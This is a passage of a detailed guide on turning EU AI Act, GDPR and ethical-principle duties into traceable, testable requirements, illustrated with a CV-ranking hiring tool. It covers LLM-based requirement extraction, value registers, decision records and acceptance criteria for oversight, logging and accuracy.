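Lawmakers intend some ambiguity, so that a rule can cover cases they haven't thought of. Otto and Antón's example comes from HIPAA, the US law on health information, which requires protection against "reasonably anticipated" threats and does not define the phrase. "Commensurate with the risks" in Article 14(3) looks like the same sort of wording. The team has to choose an interpretation, flag it for its lawyer and keep it next to the words it interprets. (Whether anyone can ever specify such terms completely is a separate problem.)

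Other ambiguities are drafting accidents, and "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3)(a) may be one. If it means that the provider must build in every oversight measure it can, the company has to build the review queue. If it lets the provider leave a feasible measure to the deployer, since the paragraph allows either type, the company could ask employers to check rejections in some other way.

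An engineer who noticed only the first reading might write it as a rule for every oversight measure *m*:

feasible(*m*) → built(*m*)

A program can check this rule against a list of measures without error. But if the second reading is correct, the rule is wrong, and a colleague who sees only the formula would not know there was another reading. Otto and Antón cite a warning from Kamsties and colleagues that formalising ambiguous text results in an "unambiguously wrong specification". Most of the people who could spot the mistake, such as the company's lawyer, also can't read formal notation. But Otto and Antón also say that logical models expose unintended ambiguities, because whoever writes the formula has to ask what the sentence means. Trying to formalise a difficult sentence early is probably worthwhile, as long as a lawyer decides which reading is correct before anyone builds from the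 formula.

Cross-references matter because they often narrow or extend a rule. Otto and Antón criticise earlier work by May and colleagues that treated outside references as satisfied by default. For the CV-ranking tool, this shortcut could change the classification. Article 6(3) excludes systems that profile people from its exemption, and Article 3(52) defines profiling by reference to the GDPR. Only the GDPR's definition mentions evaluating someone's performance at work, so a reader who stopped at Article 6(3) might associate profiling with advertising and miss that it could cover ranking CVs.

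Exceptions create an order of priority among rules. Some researchers in the survey used defeasible logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception (a "defeater") applies. Article 14(5) has this structure. It applies only to remote biometric identification and requires two competent people to verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, except in uses such as border control where the check is disproportionate under the law. Otto and Antón thought defeasible logic was a natural fit for law, but they found no available system that used it for requirements engineering.

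Laws change too, and amendments can introduce contradictions into a text that had none. Otto and Antón therefore want each link between a law and a requirement to include the date the link was made. Courts can change a rule's effect without changing its wording, as the *SCHUFA* judgment did for Article 22 of the GDPR. Official guidance helps interpret the law but lacks its legal standing and may be wrong.

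### Extracting rights as well as duties

Otto and Antón complained that few of the approaches they surveyed kept thorough links back to the legal text. One exception was a method Antón had developed with Travis Breaux. In *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements*, Breaux and Antón (2008) applied it to the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule and extracted 300 rules on access to medical information.

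In their method, an analyst labels each statement in the regulation as a definition, a right, an obligation or a constraint. A right is something a person or organisation may do, and an obligation is something they must do. A prohibition counts as an obligation to refrain, and a statement that someone need not do something counts as a right. The definitions then give a hierarchy of the parties. Under HIPAA, a group health plan is a kind of health plan, which is a kind of "covered entity", so it has to follow the rules for all three. In the AI Act, providers and deployers are both "operators", so a search for "provider" alone would miss any duty addressed to operators.

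The analyst turns exceptions into priorities between rules and records which paragraph each rule and constraint came from. For every statement in the regulation, the analyst must either derive a requirement or mark the statement as irrelevant to the business. Breaux and Antón worked through the text and found that May and colleagues were wrong to assume that each paragraph holds exactly one rule.

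The method also looks for duties that a right implies. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a rejected applicant has this right, the employer has a duty to explain the tool's role in the decision and will need the tool to supply the reasons for the score. A team that collected only explicit duties could easily miss this one. Galli and colleagues exclude rights from their extraction, although they note that a right implies a duty on somebody else.

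The analyst does the extraction by hand, which is slow, and Breaux and Antón had tested the method only on HIPAA documents. It also calls for legal and technical knowledge that few people combine. *Systematic Mapping Study on Requirements Engineering for Regulatory Compliance of Software Systems* (Kosenkov, Elahidoost and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 280 studies, selected from 6,914 published from 2017 to 2023. Only about 13.6% of the 280, or some 38 studies, considered involving both software engineers and legal experts in developing methods. The figure describes published research, and companies may involve both more or less often. But a team that adopts a method from this literature should not assume that a lawyer helped to design it.

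### Extraction with language models

Recent tools use a language model for most of the reading. Galli and colleagues' pipeline finds sentences with words such as "shall" and "must", filters out those that impose no duty, and splits the rest into their parts. *LLM-assisted Extraction of Regulatory Requirements* (Abualhaija, Ceci and colleagues, 2025) describes XTRAREG, which drafts requirements for two GDPR rights, data access and data portability. *From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes Reg2Req, which takes a whole regulation, selects the clauses that imply something about software, and drafts requirements from them.

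| | AI Act pipeline | XTRAREG | Reg2Req |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The AI Act, by sentence, with the surrounding and cited paragraphs | The GDPR, plus guidelines and other sources that experts chose | The GDPR and the AI Act, by paragraph, without recitals |
| Output | Obligations split into parts and linked in a searchable graph | Privacy requirements, each with a legal reference and a rationale | General software requirements, each with a plain-language explanation |
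| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Judges | Five legal researchers, on 60 sentences | One expert in law and engineering | Six requirements engineers without legal training, on 1,091 requirements |
| Quality | 93% of sentences sorted correctly; addressee right in over 99% | 81.8% of requirements correct for access, 85.7% for portability | Mean correctness 3.74 out of 5 for the GDPR, 3.54 for the AI Act |

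These scores can't be used to rank the tools, because identifying who must act is much easier than writing a correct requirement, and the judges had different training and standards.

The agreement figures for the AI Act pipeline also need careful reading, because the experts may have disagreed less than the figures suggest. Galli and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement between judges and 0 means no more than chance. Alpha was 0.29 for sorting sentences and slightly below zero for addressees, which they interpret as systematic disagreement among the experts. But alpha can be close to zero even when judges almost always agree, if nearly all their answers are the same, and here nearly every answer was "correct". The addressee result is therefore compatible with very little disagreement. *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Raulino Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues,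 2025), a related paper from the same group, reports strong performance on the AI Act and more difficulty with the GDPR, so a team should not expect equal quality for its data protection rows.

XTRAREG has the best benchmark of the three, because legal experts and engineers first extracted 108 requirements by hand. They drew on guidelines, court decisions and academic work as well as the GDPR. For example, the GDPR lets people receive the data they have "provided", and under the official guidelines this includes data that a service observes, such as location and search history. An engineer reading only the GDPR could take it to mean just what a user typed in. Where sources disagreed, Abualhaija and colleagues followed the most authoritative one and kept a link to the other. They also treated an unmet binding requirement as a breach, but an unmet best practice only as a warning.

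The model did not go into as much depth as the experts. In one configuration it produced about 22 requirements on access, compared with their 61, though one of its requirements can cover several of theirs. It relied mostly on the GDPR even when given the other sources. Its legal references fully supported 68.2% of the requirements on access and 50% of those on portability. Some requirements just restated the law, and some missed exceptions.

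Reg2Req tends to include too much. Its accuracy figures imply that it missed about six of the GDPR clauses that the annotators had marked as relevant, and almost none in the AI Act. But it wrongly included 61 clauses from the GDPR and 113 from the AI Act, nearly half of the AI Act clauses it kept. One of the wrongly included clauses was Article 1(3) of the GDPR, a principle about the free movement of personal data within the EU. Reg2Req turned it into a requirement that the system not restrict or prohibit this movement. Read literally, that might stop the CV-ranking company from limiting who can export applications.

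The requirements the tool drafts from relevant clauses lose the most marks where an exception or condition qualifies the duty. One requirement scored 1 out of 5 because it required the system to "respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4" without stating them. Nair and Anish did not have the tool resolve cross-references, and it missed about one in seven of them.

Its explanations are more reliably clear than its requirements are correct. The judges rated the explanations above 4.9 out of 5 for clarity. In a separate study, 25 practitioners reported their confidence in acting on five requirements, which rose from 2.44 to 3.42 out of 5 after they read the explanations. The added confidence is helpful if the requirement is right. The practitioners also noticed a concern or ambiguity in 59% of cases, up from 40%, so the explanations did not simply make them complacent. Still,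 someone with legal training should check each requirement before a developer relies on its explanation and builds it.

### What a reviewer should look for

Today's models are considerably stronger than the three in the table, but some faults persist. TERE4AI, which uses a 2026 model, drafted requirements for the open-source résumé-ranking tool and a medical imaging tool, and five experts rated nearly all of a sample of 37 highly. For six of these, at least one expert objected that the requirement was not specific to the system. All six came from provisions that give an option or apply only under a stated condition. One expert scored two of the six low for correctness, objecting that their "must" priority created "an obligation not stated" in the law.

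For the CV-ranking tool, errors of this sort could look like the following.

| Error | Faulty entry | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option written as a duty | "The company must collect applicants' ethnicity to test for bias" | The Act permits the use of such data under strict conditions; it does not require it |
| Lost condition | "Two recruiters must confirm every rejection" | Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification |
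| Wrong addressee | "The company must inform applicants that a high-risk system is in use" | Article 26 gives this duty to the employer; the company can supply a template |
| Unresolved reference | "The instructions must include the information in Article 13(3)" | List the items, such as known limitations and oversight measures |
| Generic wording | "The tool must allow effective human oversight" | State what a recruiter must be able to see, decide and reverse |
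| Hidden interpretation | "The company must build in every feasible oversight measure" | Record the other reading and the lawyer's reasons for rejecting it |

The reviewer should compare each entry with the original wording, because several of these entries look sensible on their own. To find missing duties, the reviewer has to work from the law to the list and check that every sentence in the applicable articles has either an entry or a written reason for having none. For Article 14(5), the reason could be "no biometric identification; depends on assumption A2", where A2 is the assumption, recorded in the assumption register, that the tool reads only text.

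## Turning ethical principles into requirements

To break a law into obligations, the team identifies who must act, under what condition, and what they must do. An ethical principle usually leaves all three open. "Fairness", for example, doesn't specify whether the software company or the employer must act, or when. Principles can also conflict, and the team then has to resolve the conflict itself. Laws conflict too, but they often contain exceptions or priorities, and a court can settle the conflicts that remain.

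To turn an ethical principle into a requirement, the team has to add an addressee, a condition and an action, whereas with a law it mostly breaks down the existing text. Other people might reasonably have added different ones, so the traceability matrix should show the team's additions as its own choices.

### The HLEG principles and ALTAI

*Implementing AI Ethics* (Agbese, Mohanani et al., 2023) traces the seven HLEG principles to four more basic ones (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and lists the topics under each of the seven.

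| HLEG principle | Topics it covers | A question for the CV-ranking tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human control | Can a recruiter form a view of an applicant before seeing the score? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fall-back plans, accuracy, reproducibility | Does the same CV get the same score on two different days? |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, data quality, access to data | Who at the employer can open a rejected applicant's CV? |
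| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Which version of the model produced this score? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation | Does a CV with an unusual layout score lower? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on society and democracy | What happens to someone whom every employer using the tool rejects? |
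| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harms, trade-offs, redress | Who puts things right if the tool misreads a CV? |

The expert group calls these headings requirements, but none of them specifies what must be true of a particular system. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) turns them into self-assessment questions. An organisation uses the list to check whether it has suitable solutions or processes for each heading or still needs them, according to DataEthics.eu's *New assessment list for trustworthy AI*. The organisation can also select the elements that fit its system and add its own, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

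ALTAI is good for finding gaps, but a "yes" is weak evidence that a requirement is met. A company can truthfully say it has a redress process when that process is an inbox nobody reads. A team with two sketches and no code will answer "not yet" to most questions, so it should turn the relevant ones into open rows in the matrix.

### From principles to design tasks

The most detailed top-down approach is in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), guidance that the European Commission requested for EU-funded research. It starts from six principles that largely overlap with the HLEG list, though robustness is not listed separately. It derives general requirements from each principle and then assigns tasks to six phases of development. The team uses a description of the system's objectives to produce a list of tasks, an ethical risk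 assessment and a plan that names who will do what.

For the CV-ranking tool, transparency could pass through the phases like this.

1. Objectives: the team checks that the purpose of the tool leaves room for explaining its results.
2. Requirements: the team decides how much explanation the tool needs. Dainow and Brey hold that a system approving personal loans must explain every individual decision, while one managing appointments needs less transparency. Ranking applicants is much closer to approving loans. They also warn that some deep learning techniques may suit transparency poorly, which favours the design with a fixed rule over the one with a learned score.
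3. High-level design: the team adds a component that reports each result and the information behind it.
4. Data: the team documents where the hiring records came from and how it corrected them.
5. Detailed design: the team describes the model in a form that outsiders can use, such as a model card, a short standard summary of a model.
6. Testing: the team asks recruiters and applicants what they think a result means.

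Only seven of the guidance's 63 tasks belong to the first two phases, and 21 belong to high-level design. A team without an architecture therefore has many tasks ahead but few requirements it can settle now. Dainow and Brey expect this, noting that requirements on transparency, accountability and oversight usually apply to the architecture and detailed design, and that at the start a team can only check whether its objectives allow for them.

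A fixed list of principles works well for problems that turn up in almost every project, such as biased data, but a team that relies on it may miss what is peculiar to hiring. Some of the requirements are also too broad to meet. One is that the system must not affect the interests of relevant groups negatively, yet any ranking that moves one group up moves another down. And many of them contain the word "MUST" in capitals, although the approach is voluntary even for EU-funded projects and the document is not official EU guidance. (Its privacy section still contains what look like two reviewer's comments, so nobody should parse its wording as they would a statute.)

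### From stakeholders' values to requirements

IEEE 7000-2021 is a voluntary engineering standard that begins with the people a system affects. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), has five processes: exploring the context, eliciting and prioritising values, defining ethical requirements, designing around risks, and managing transparency. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how to use it. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

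1. The team describes how and where people will use the system and identifies the stakeholders, including those who never touch it.
2. It asks them three questions, each based on a moral theory. Which values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale (utilitarianism)? What would it do to the character of the people affected in the long run (virtue ethics)? Which values do the team's own members want to preserve in society (duty ethics)? If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.
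3. The team groups the answers into core values, which people want for their own sake, and value qualities, the forms a core value takes in this setting. It then adds qualities from the law and the philosophical literature that nobody mentioned.
4. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups. Their criteria include whether the system is good for society and whether the organisation uses people merely as a means.
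5. For each value quality, the team writes an ethical value requirement, which can be technical or organisational.
6. The team asks what could prevent each requirement from being met and writes a system requirement to counter each threat.

The team records the whole chain, with numbers, in a Value Register. Suppose rejected applicants say in interviews that they don't want to feel judged by a machine they cannot question. The entry could look like this.

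| Step | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Stakeholder statement | "Applicants should not feel judged by a machine they cannot question" |
| Core value | Dignity |
| Value qualities | Being able to answer back; knowing the reasons |
| Ethical value requirement | An applicant who disagrees with a result can easily put their case to a person who can change it, and can understand the reasons for it |
| Organisational measure | The employer names a recruiter to answer these requests and gives that person time |
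| Threats | The applicant doesn't know they can object; the employer fills the vacancy before anyone reads the objection; the reason is a stock phrase |
| Functional requirement | An applicant can contest a rejection from the message that announces it, and a recruiter reconsiders the application before the employer fills the vacancy |
| Non-functional requirement | Applicants who read the reasons can explain in their own words which part of the job description they did not meet |

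Like the "reverse" button, this function needs a quality requirement, or the employer could answer every objection with the same sentence. Neither requirement includes the word "feel" from the original statement, though. An applicant could contest a result, get a clear answer and still feel judged by a machine, so the team should keep the original statement and ask applicants about it during the pilot.

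The new function also affects A6 in the assumption register, that applicants never interact with the tool. The team should either send objections straight to a recruiter or recheck the transparency duties in Article 50.

Asking stakeholders produces a long list of values. In three case studies that Spiekermann and Winkler cite, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average, and students who analysed a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 54 values that its platform could violate and 63 that it promoted.

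Spiekermann and Winkler also warn that ready-made lists of principles influence what people notice. Students in Vienna analysed a system that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop. One group read a list of principles and named privacy as the most important issue. Another group visited the shop and talked to customers instead, and chose helpfulness. Because only the second group visited the shop, the list may not explain the difference. It still seems sensible to interview applicants before showing anyone the HLEG principles, and then use the principles to look for omissions.

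This route is expensive and works badly if started late. In the telemedicine case, managers were reluctant to rethink a business purpose they had already fixed. The standard also calls for suppliers who will open their systems to inspection, which could be a problem for the design with a bought-in language model. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform estimated that the method changes 80–85% of how one designs a system, but would use it again. The consultancy msg Plaut says in an interview in IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* that its workshops helped address a works council's concerns about an AI assistant early on. This is the consultancy's own account, but it may be relevant to the CV-ranking tool, since employers that buy it may well have works councils too.

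In *The Ethical Requirements Stack*, Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson (2026) object that the standard's phases can fit poorly with agile development, in which teams build and revise software in short cycles. They break each ethical theme into smaller and smaller items that a team can revise in any cycle. In two workshops on a fitness app, ten researchers and ChatGPT produced 869 requirements, 620 of them from ChatGPT. Writing ethical requirements evidently takes little effort now, and most of the work will be choosing among them.

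### Values as goals in a model

A goal model is a diagram or table of what a system should achieve, broken down into the tasks that achieve it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) adds values to such a model as "normative goals", next to the functional goals. The method uses domain assumptions and stakeholder interviews or workshops to produce a model, a set of rules and a list of conflicts between them.

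Each normative goal has the attributes of a functional goal, such as the condition to achieve and the event that triggers it. It also has a source, a class (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural), a principle and a proxy, which is something concrete that stands in for the principle. In the example of a network of medical sensors worn by a patient, the principle is autonomy and the proxy is consent. Software then translates the goals and tasks into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional deadlines and exceptions, and a checker searches for situations in which two rules conflict.

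The checker found one such situation in the sensor network. If a patient reduces their consent while the system is monitoring them outdoors, one rule stops the monitoring and another requires it. Two rules for the CV-ranking tool could collide in a similar way:

- when an applicant contests a rejection, then a recruiter reviews the application within five days;
- when a vacancy closes, then the tool deletes the applications.

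If the system deletes applications when a vacancy closes, there is nothing left to review when an applicant objects the next day. A program can detect this conflict only if the model also contains the assumption that nobody can review a deleted application. Once the team sees the conflict, it can add an exception, such as keeping applications until the period for objections ends.

Silva Junior and colleagues have stakeholders negotiate the resolution and record their reasons. They treat safety and certification as fixed and allow trade-offs on values like privacy, autonomy and fairness. This division doesn't work for the CV-ranking tool, because EU law already governs much of privacy and fairness. The team has to decide whether a requirement is negotiable based on its source rather than its topic.

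The formal notation can also hide mistakes. The consent goal is to monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised, but its formula forbids unauthorised monitoring only when consent is full. Under partial consent, where the restriction matters most, the formula does not forbid any monitoring. Other goals in the model may cover that case, but a program that looks for conflicts will not detect a rule that is too weak. Silva Junior and colleagues also demonstrate the method only on the sensor network. The method seems best suited to values that a team can express as events and responses, such as "a recruiter reviews the objection". A requirement such as "the reasons are clear" does not fit this form well.

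### Trials with practitioners

The EU-funded AIOLIA project paired academic and industrial partners to turn ethical principles into practical measures for six European uses of AI. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners found it easier and more natural to talk about risks than about ethics alone. This is an impression, as the project did not compare the two framings in an experiment, but it fits with interviews by Agbese and colleagues, in which ten Finnish software executives treated robustness and safety as a matter of risk and privacy as a matter of law.

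A risk framing can lead people to discuss the wrong party's risk. The risks that motivated AIOLIA's industrial partners included inefficiency and legal consequences for the organisation. For the CV-ranking tool, "we could be sued for discrimination" and "a qualified applicant never gets an interview" may describe the same event, but they suggest different measures. The company could reduce its risk of being sued by changing its contracts, but this would not help the applicant. Each entry should therefore name who would be harmed.

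The partners produced 175 measures, 101 technical and 74 organisational. Every principle had both kinds except human oversight, which had only technical ones. This omission is worrying for anyone designing a review screen, because the screen achieves little if recruiters have no time to read it. A possible explanation, from one use case, is that people prefer the measures they know, so data scientists choose technical solutions and lawyers choose governance.

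The partners also listed auditability under robustness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and accountability, and accuracy under both human oversight and non-maleficence. A matrix should therefore let a requirement link to several principles. For systems at an early stage, Bayerl and colleagues recommend marking results as "preliminary" or "forward-looking" and revisiting them once the system is in place.

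Training sessions revealed similar difficulties. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, had participants identify ethical issues in a realistic case, match them to the HLEG principles, choose measures and look for tensions between principles. They ran eleven pilot sessions with 432 people, 250 of them engineering students at a single event. Participants readily raised ethical questions but struggled to match them to principles and to put tensions into words. An issue that one person classified as privacy might move to well-being during the discussion.

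People's professional backgrounds affected which requirements they considered first. Lawyers quickly turned to privacy and non-discrimination, many engineers to robustness, and policymakers and civil society representatives often to non-discrimination and well-being. Technical experts sometimes focused on one problem and overlooked the rest, while reviewers wanted to address everything at once. Limiting each case to eight measures helped because it made people choose, which exposed the tensions. The pattern is plausible, but the organisers relied on informal observation and did not measure learning, and only one session, with 15 people, was for AI researchers and engineers. A small team could have an engineer and a lawyer match the same issues separately, then discuss where they differ.

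### Recording a conflict between principles

To find out whether the tool ranks disabled applicants or ethnic minorities lower, the company needs to know who belongs to these groups. But to protect privacy, it should collect as little of this information as possible. Dainow and Brey insist that nobody should use data minimisation to hide bias, and that work on bias should not harm privacy rights. These two conditions do not settle what the company should do.

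Ranking the principles doesn't resolve the conflict between them either. Under IEEE 7000, stakeholders rank core values and do not treat them as trade-offs. But a team that put privacy first might collect no data, and one that put fairness first might question every applicant. The better choices depend on whom the team asks, how much it asks and who keeps the answers. Prégent and Grinbaum advise looking for measures that serve several principles at once, then justifying any remaining trade-off. A decision record for the tool could read as follows.

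| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Should the company collect data on ethnicity and disability to test the ranking for bias? |
| Principles in conflict | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; privacy and data governance |
| Legal limits | Conditions in the AI Act and the GDPR on using sensitive data; the lawyer confirms them before any collection |
| Options | (a) Compare pairs of CVs that differ only in details such as the name; (b) question all applicants at pilot customers; (c) question paid volunteers |
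| Decision | (a) now, then (c) with 300 volunteers; an outside body stores their answers separately and deletes them after the test |
| Reasons | (a) needs no sensitive data but only detects the effect of the details changed; under (b), applicants may feel they have to answer; volunteers can refuse without risking a job |
| Dissent | Data scientist: 300 volunteers may include only 12 with a disability, so one person would shift that group's selection rate by 8 percentage points; prefers (b) |
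| Decided by | Product owner, 5 March 2027 |
| Reopen if | The paired test shows a gap, an applicant complains of discrimination, or the legal conditions change |

Bayerl and colleagues recommend documenting disagreements as well as outcomes, so that people can revisit decisions later. Here, the dissent also helps future readers interpret the test. If the volunteers' results show no difference for disabled applicants, the data scientist's figure is a reason not to conclude that none exists. The record does not settle which measure of fairness to apply, since some measures conflict.

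### Telling commitments apart from legal duties

Ethical sources can extend a legal right to more people, or cover harms that the law does little to address. The law covers the HLEG principles unevenly. When TERE4AI matched requirements from the AI Act to them, only 2 of its 537 alignments concerned environmental well-being. But law and ethics often overlap within a single feature, such as the contest function, which the team should split into separate rows.

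| Requirement | Source | Status | Who may drop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The employer can explain the tool's role in a decision that the applicant has a right to have explained | AI Act, Article 86 | Legal duty of the employer, which the tool supports | Nobody, while the duty applies |
| An applicant can contest a decision based solely on automated processing | GDPR, Article 22(3) | Legal duty of the employer, where the paragraph applies | Nobody; the lawyer decides whether it applies |
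| Every rejected applicant can contest the result, even after a recruiter's full review | Applicant interviews; accountability | Voluntary commitment | Product owner, with written reasons |
| Every rejection message includes the reasons, without a request | Applicant interviews; transparency | Voluntary commitment | Product owner, with written reasons |

The wording of each requirement should show whether it is a legal duty. The team can reserve "must" for legal duties in the source column and write "the company has decided to" for the rest, regardless of any capitalized terms in the original guidance. Following a standard doesn't change whether a requirement is a legal duty. ISO/IEC/IEEE describe the use of IEEE standards as "wholly voluntary" and warn that complying with one does not amount to complying with the law.

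People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a legal duty as optional because it is listed under an ethical heading. In the fitness-app workshops, the top entry under privacy was to ensure compliance with the GDPR. In the sensor network, the consent goal was classed as ethical, legal and social, and its source combined data protection law with medical ethics. Someone looking to cut costs could not tell from either entry how much of it the law requires.

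A row's status can also change. If the company promises the contest function in a customer's contract, the product owner can no longer decide alone to drop it, so the team should change the mark to "contractual duty" and link the row to the clause.

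## Writing functional and non-functional requirements that can be tested

An engineer can't build from most duties and commitments, even when each has a source and a status. The team first has to allocate each one by deciding what combination of functions, qualities, data requirements and organisational measures will meet it. The team then writes acceptance criteria precise enough that two people looking at the same test results would agree on whether the tool had passed.

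### Allocating each duty

For each entry, the team can ask what the tool must do, how well it must do it, what data the team must have and in what condition, and what people must do that software can't. Four entries for the CV-ranking tool could read as follows.

| Duty | Function | Quality | Data requirement | Organisational measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Hold each suggested rejection until a recruiter confirms or reverses it | Recruiters notice bad suggestions at their normal workload | Test CVs that the tool is known to rank wrongly | The employer gives recruiters time and authority |
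| Logging (Article 12) | Record every score, model version and decision | The records are complete, and any alteration leaves a trace | A retention period; no CV text in the log | Someone at the employer reads the logs |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Flag CVs that the tool could not read properly | Few qualified applicants fall below the cut-off | CVs that recruiters have labelled, from every country of sale | Employers put their real criteria in the job description |
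| Non-discrimination (equality law) | Report results by group | A limit on the gap between groups | Hiring records checked for past bias; group data from volunteers | The employer drops criteria it cannot justify |

A team can leave a cell empty if it writes down why. The industrial and academic partners in the AIOLIA project listed only technical measures for human oversight, so they would have had to explain the empty cell in the last column.

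Villamizar and colleagues do something similar for their imagined hiring platform by assigning each concern to a task and the people involved in it. They assign fairness to the data scientists who train the language model, and human oversight to the data scientists and domain experts who generate explanations. That is reasonable for part of human oversight, but recruiters also need time to read the explanations. PerSpecML, one of the two methods they want to combine, sorts 60 concerns into five perspectives: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. The list is a useful check on the first three columns, but the last column needs separate attention because the employer's organisation is not one of the perspectives.

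Allocation can also reveal side effects. Di Scala and colleagues propose linking what each component does to the principles it supports and to those it harms or might harm. In their example, a recommender system may support robustness by giving consistent results but reduce diversity by favouring popular items. For the CV-ranking tool, a detailed log supports accountability but harms privacy. Hiding applicants' names from recruiters supports non-discrimination but might make it harder to notice when the tool has mixed up two people. If the matrix contains only positive links, whoever approves the log will probably not think to consult the data protection officer.

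### The parts of an acceptance criterion

The robustness entry in the sample specification by Villamizar and colleagues is about performance "under input perturbations", but it doesn't define which changes to the input count or how much performance may drop. For the CV-ranking tool, one relevant change is layout, because an applicant shouldn't lose an interview for using a two-column CV.

| Part | Question | Entry for robustness to layout |
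| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | What does the tester count? | CVs whose suggested outcome changes when the same text appears in another layout |
| Threshold | Which result passes? | At most 2%, in each country |
| Population | Whose cases does the test cover? | 1,000 real CVs from each country where the tool is on sale |
| Conditions | Under what circumstances? | The model version due for release, at the cut-off employers will use, with one-column, two-column and scanned versions |
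| Test | Who does what, and when? | A tester scores all three versions of each CV before every release |
| Owner | Who answers for the result? | Lead engineer; only the product owner may change the threshold |

The requirement says "in each country" because the tool could otherwise pass overall while failing in one country. If the team tested 800 German and 200 Portuguese CVs together, and the outcome changed for 4 of the German ones and 16 of the Portuguese, the overall rate would be 2%. The tool would pass, although layout had decided the outcome for 8% of the Portuguese applicants.

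Before agreeing to a threshold, it helps to work out how many people it would affect. At 2%, about eight of a vacancy's 400 applicants would get a result that depends on how they formatted their CV. The product owner may accept this only if a recruiter reads all the rejected CVs. A team with no prototype can't know whether 2% is achievable, but it should still write down a provisional figure and the reason for it. If it waits for the first results, it will be tempted to set the threshold at whatever the tool scores.

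### Human oversight as more than a button

In the test for the first matrix row, recruiters reversed planted rejections that the testers had pointed out. This shows that the button is easy to use, but not whether recruiters would have noticed the errors on their own.

To test that, the team could give recruiters 400 suggested rejections and two hours to review them, the workload that leaves 18 seconds for each CV. The team would include 20 well-qualified applicants without telling the recruiters. A second group of recruiters would review the same CVs in the same time without seeing the scores. Suppose that recruiters without scores find 15 of the 20 on average, and recruiters with scores find 8. Then the tool has made recruiters worse at the oversight the law requires of them, even though all its controls work. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act covers this problem by requiring that the people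 overseeing a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

If the matrix recorded oversight only as "a recruiter can reverse any suggested rejection", the row would be marked "passed" in either case, so the team needs a second criterion.

- Measure: the share of planted, well-qualified applicants whom recruiters rescue.
- Threshold: at least 70%, and no lower than for recruiters who see no scores.
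- Population: 20 recruiters from at least four pilot customers.
- Conditions: the number of CVs per hour that those customers actually expect.
- Test: as above, with new planted CVs each time.
- Owner: product owner, because a failure may require a change to the design or to customers' contracts.

With the invented results, the tool fails on both counts, at 40% against 75%. The team could show the CV before the score, release cases in smaller batches, or set a maximum workload in the instructions for use. It would then repeat the test, because none of these changes is certain to work.

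### What the log has to make possible

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime. A developer could meet the wording with a file of timestamps that nobody can interpret. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft standard on logging, defines traceability under Article 12 more usefully, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

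For the CV-ranking tool, this means recording the model version, vacancy, score, cut-off and recruiter's decision. The vacancy entry could reveal misuse, such as a manager running current employees' CVs through the tool.

The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. For example, a recruiter might confirm a rejection without opening the CV. A log that records only clicks would contain just the confirmation, so the tool should also record that the CV was not opened.

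The log's retention period is harder to set. The Act sets a minimum of six months. Under the draft, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must also plan to keep the log long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. A rejected applicant can't get the job once somebody else has it, and may learn of a pattern of discrimination only a year later. But data protection law does not allow the employer to keep personal data longer than necessary. The team could record a reference number instead of the CV, and let the lawyer set the period for each country based on the deadlines for discrimination claims.

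In the acceptance test for this definition, an engineer who did not build the log picks rejections at random and tries to reconstruct each one from the log alone. A log that fails for 5% of rejections would still pass a test of 50 about 8% of the time, so 50 successes don't show that the log is complete. If 300 out of 300 reconstructions succeed, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A script can do most of these reconstructions, so the larger sample takes little extra work.

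Detailed logs also record how long each recruiter spends on each CV, which amounts to monitoring the employer's staff. In many countries the works council will want a say in this. The organisational measure is an agreement on who may see those figures and for what purpose.

### Accuracy and the choice of what to count

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the level and the measure in the instructions for use. Suppose a pilot produces 1,000 applications for similar jobs, and recruiters judge 360 of the applicants qualified. The tool puts 180 applicants above the cut-off, all of them qualified.

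| | Qualified | Not qualified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the cut-off | 180 | 0 |
| Suggested rejection | 180 | 640 |

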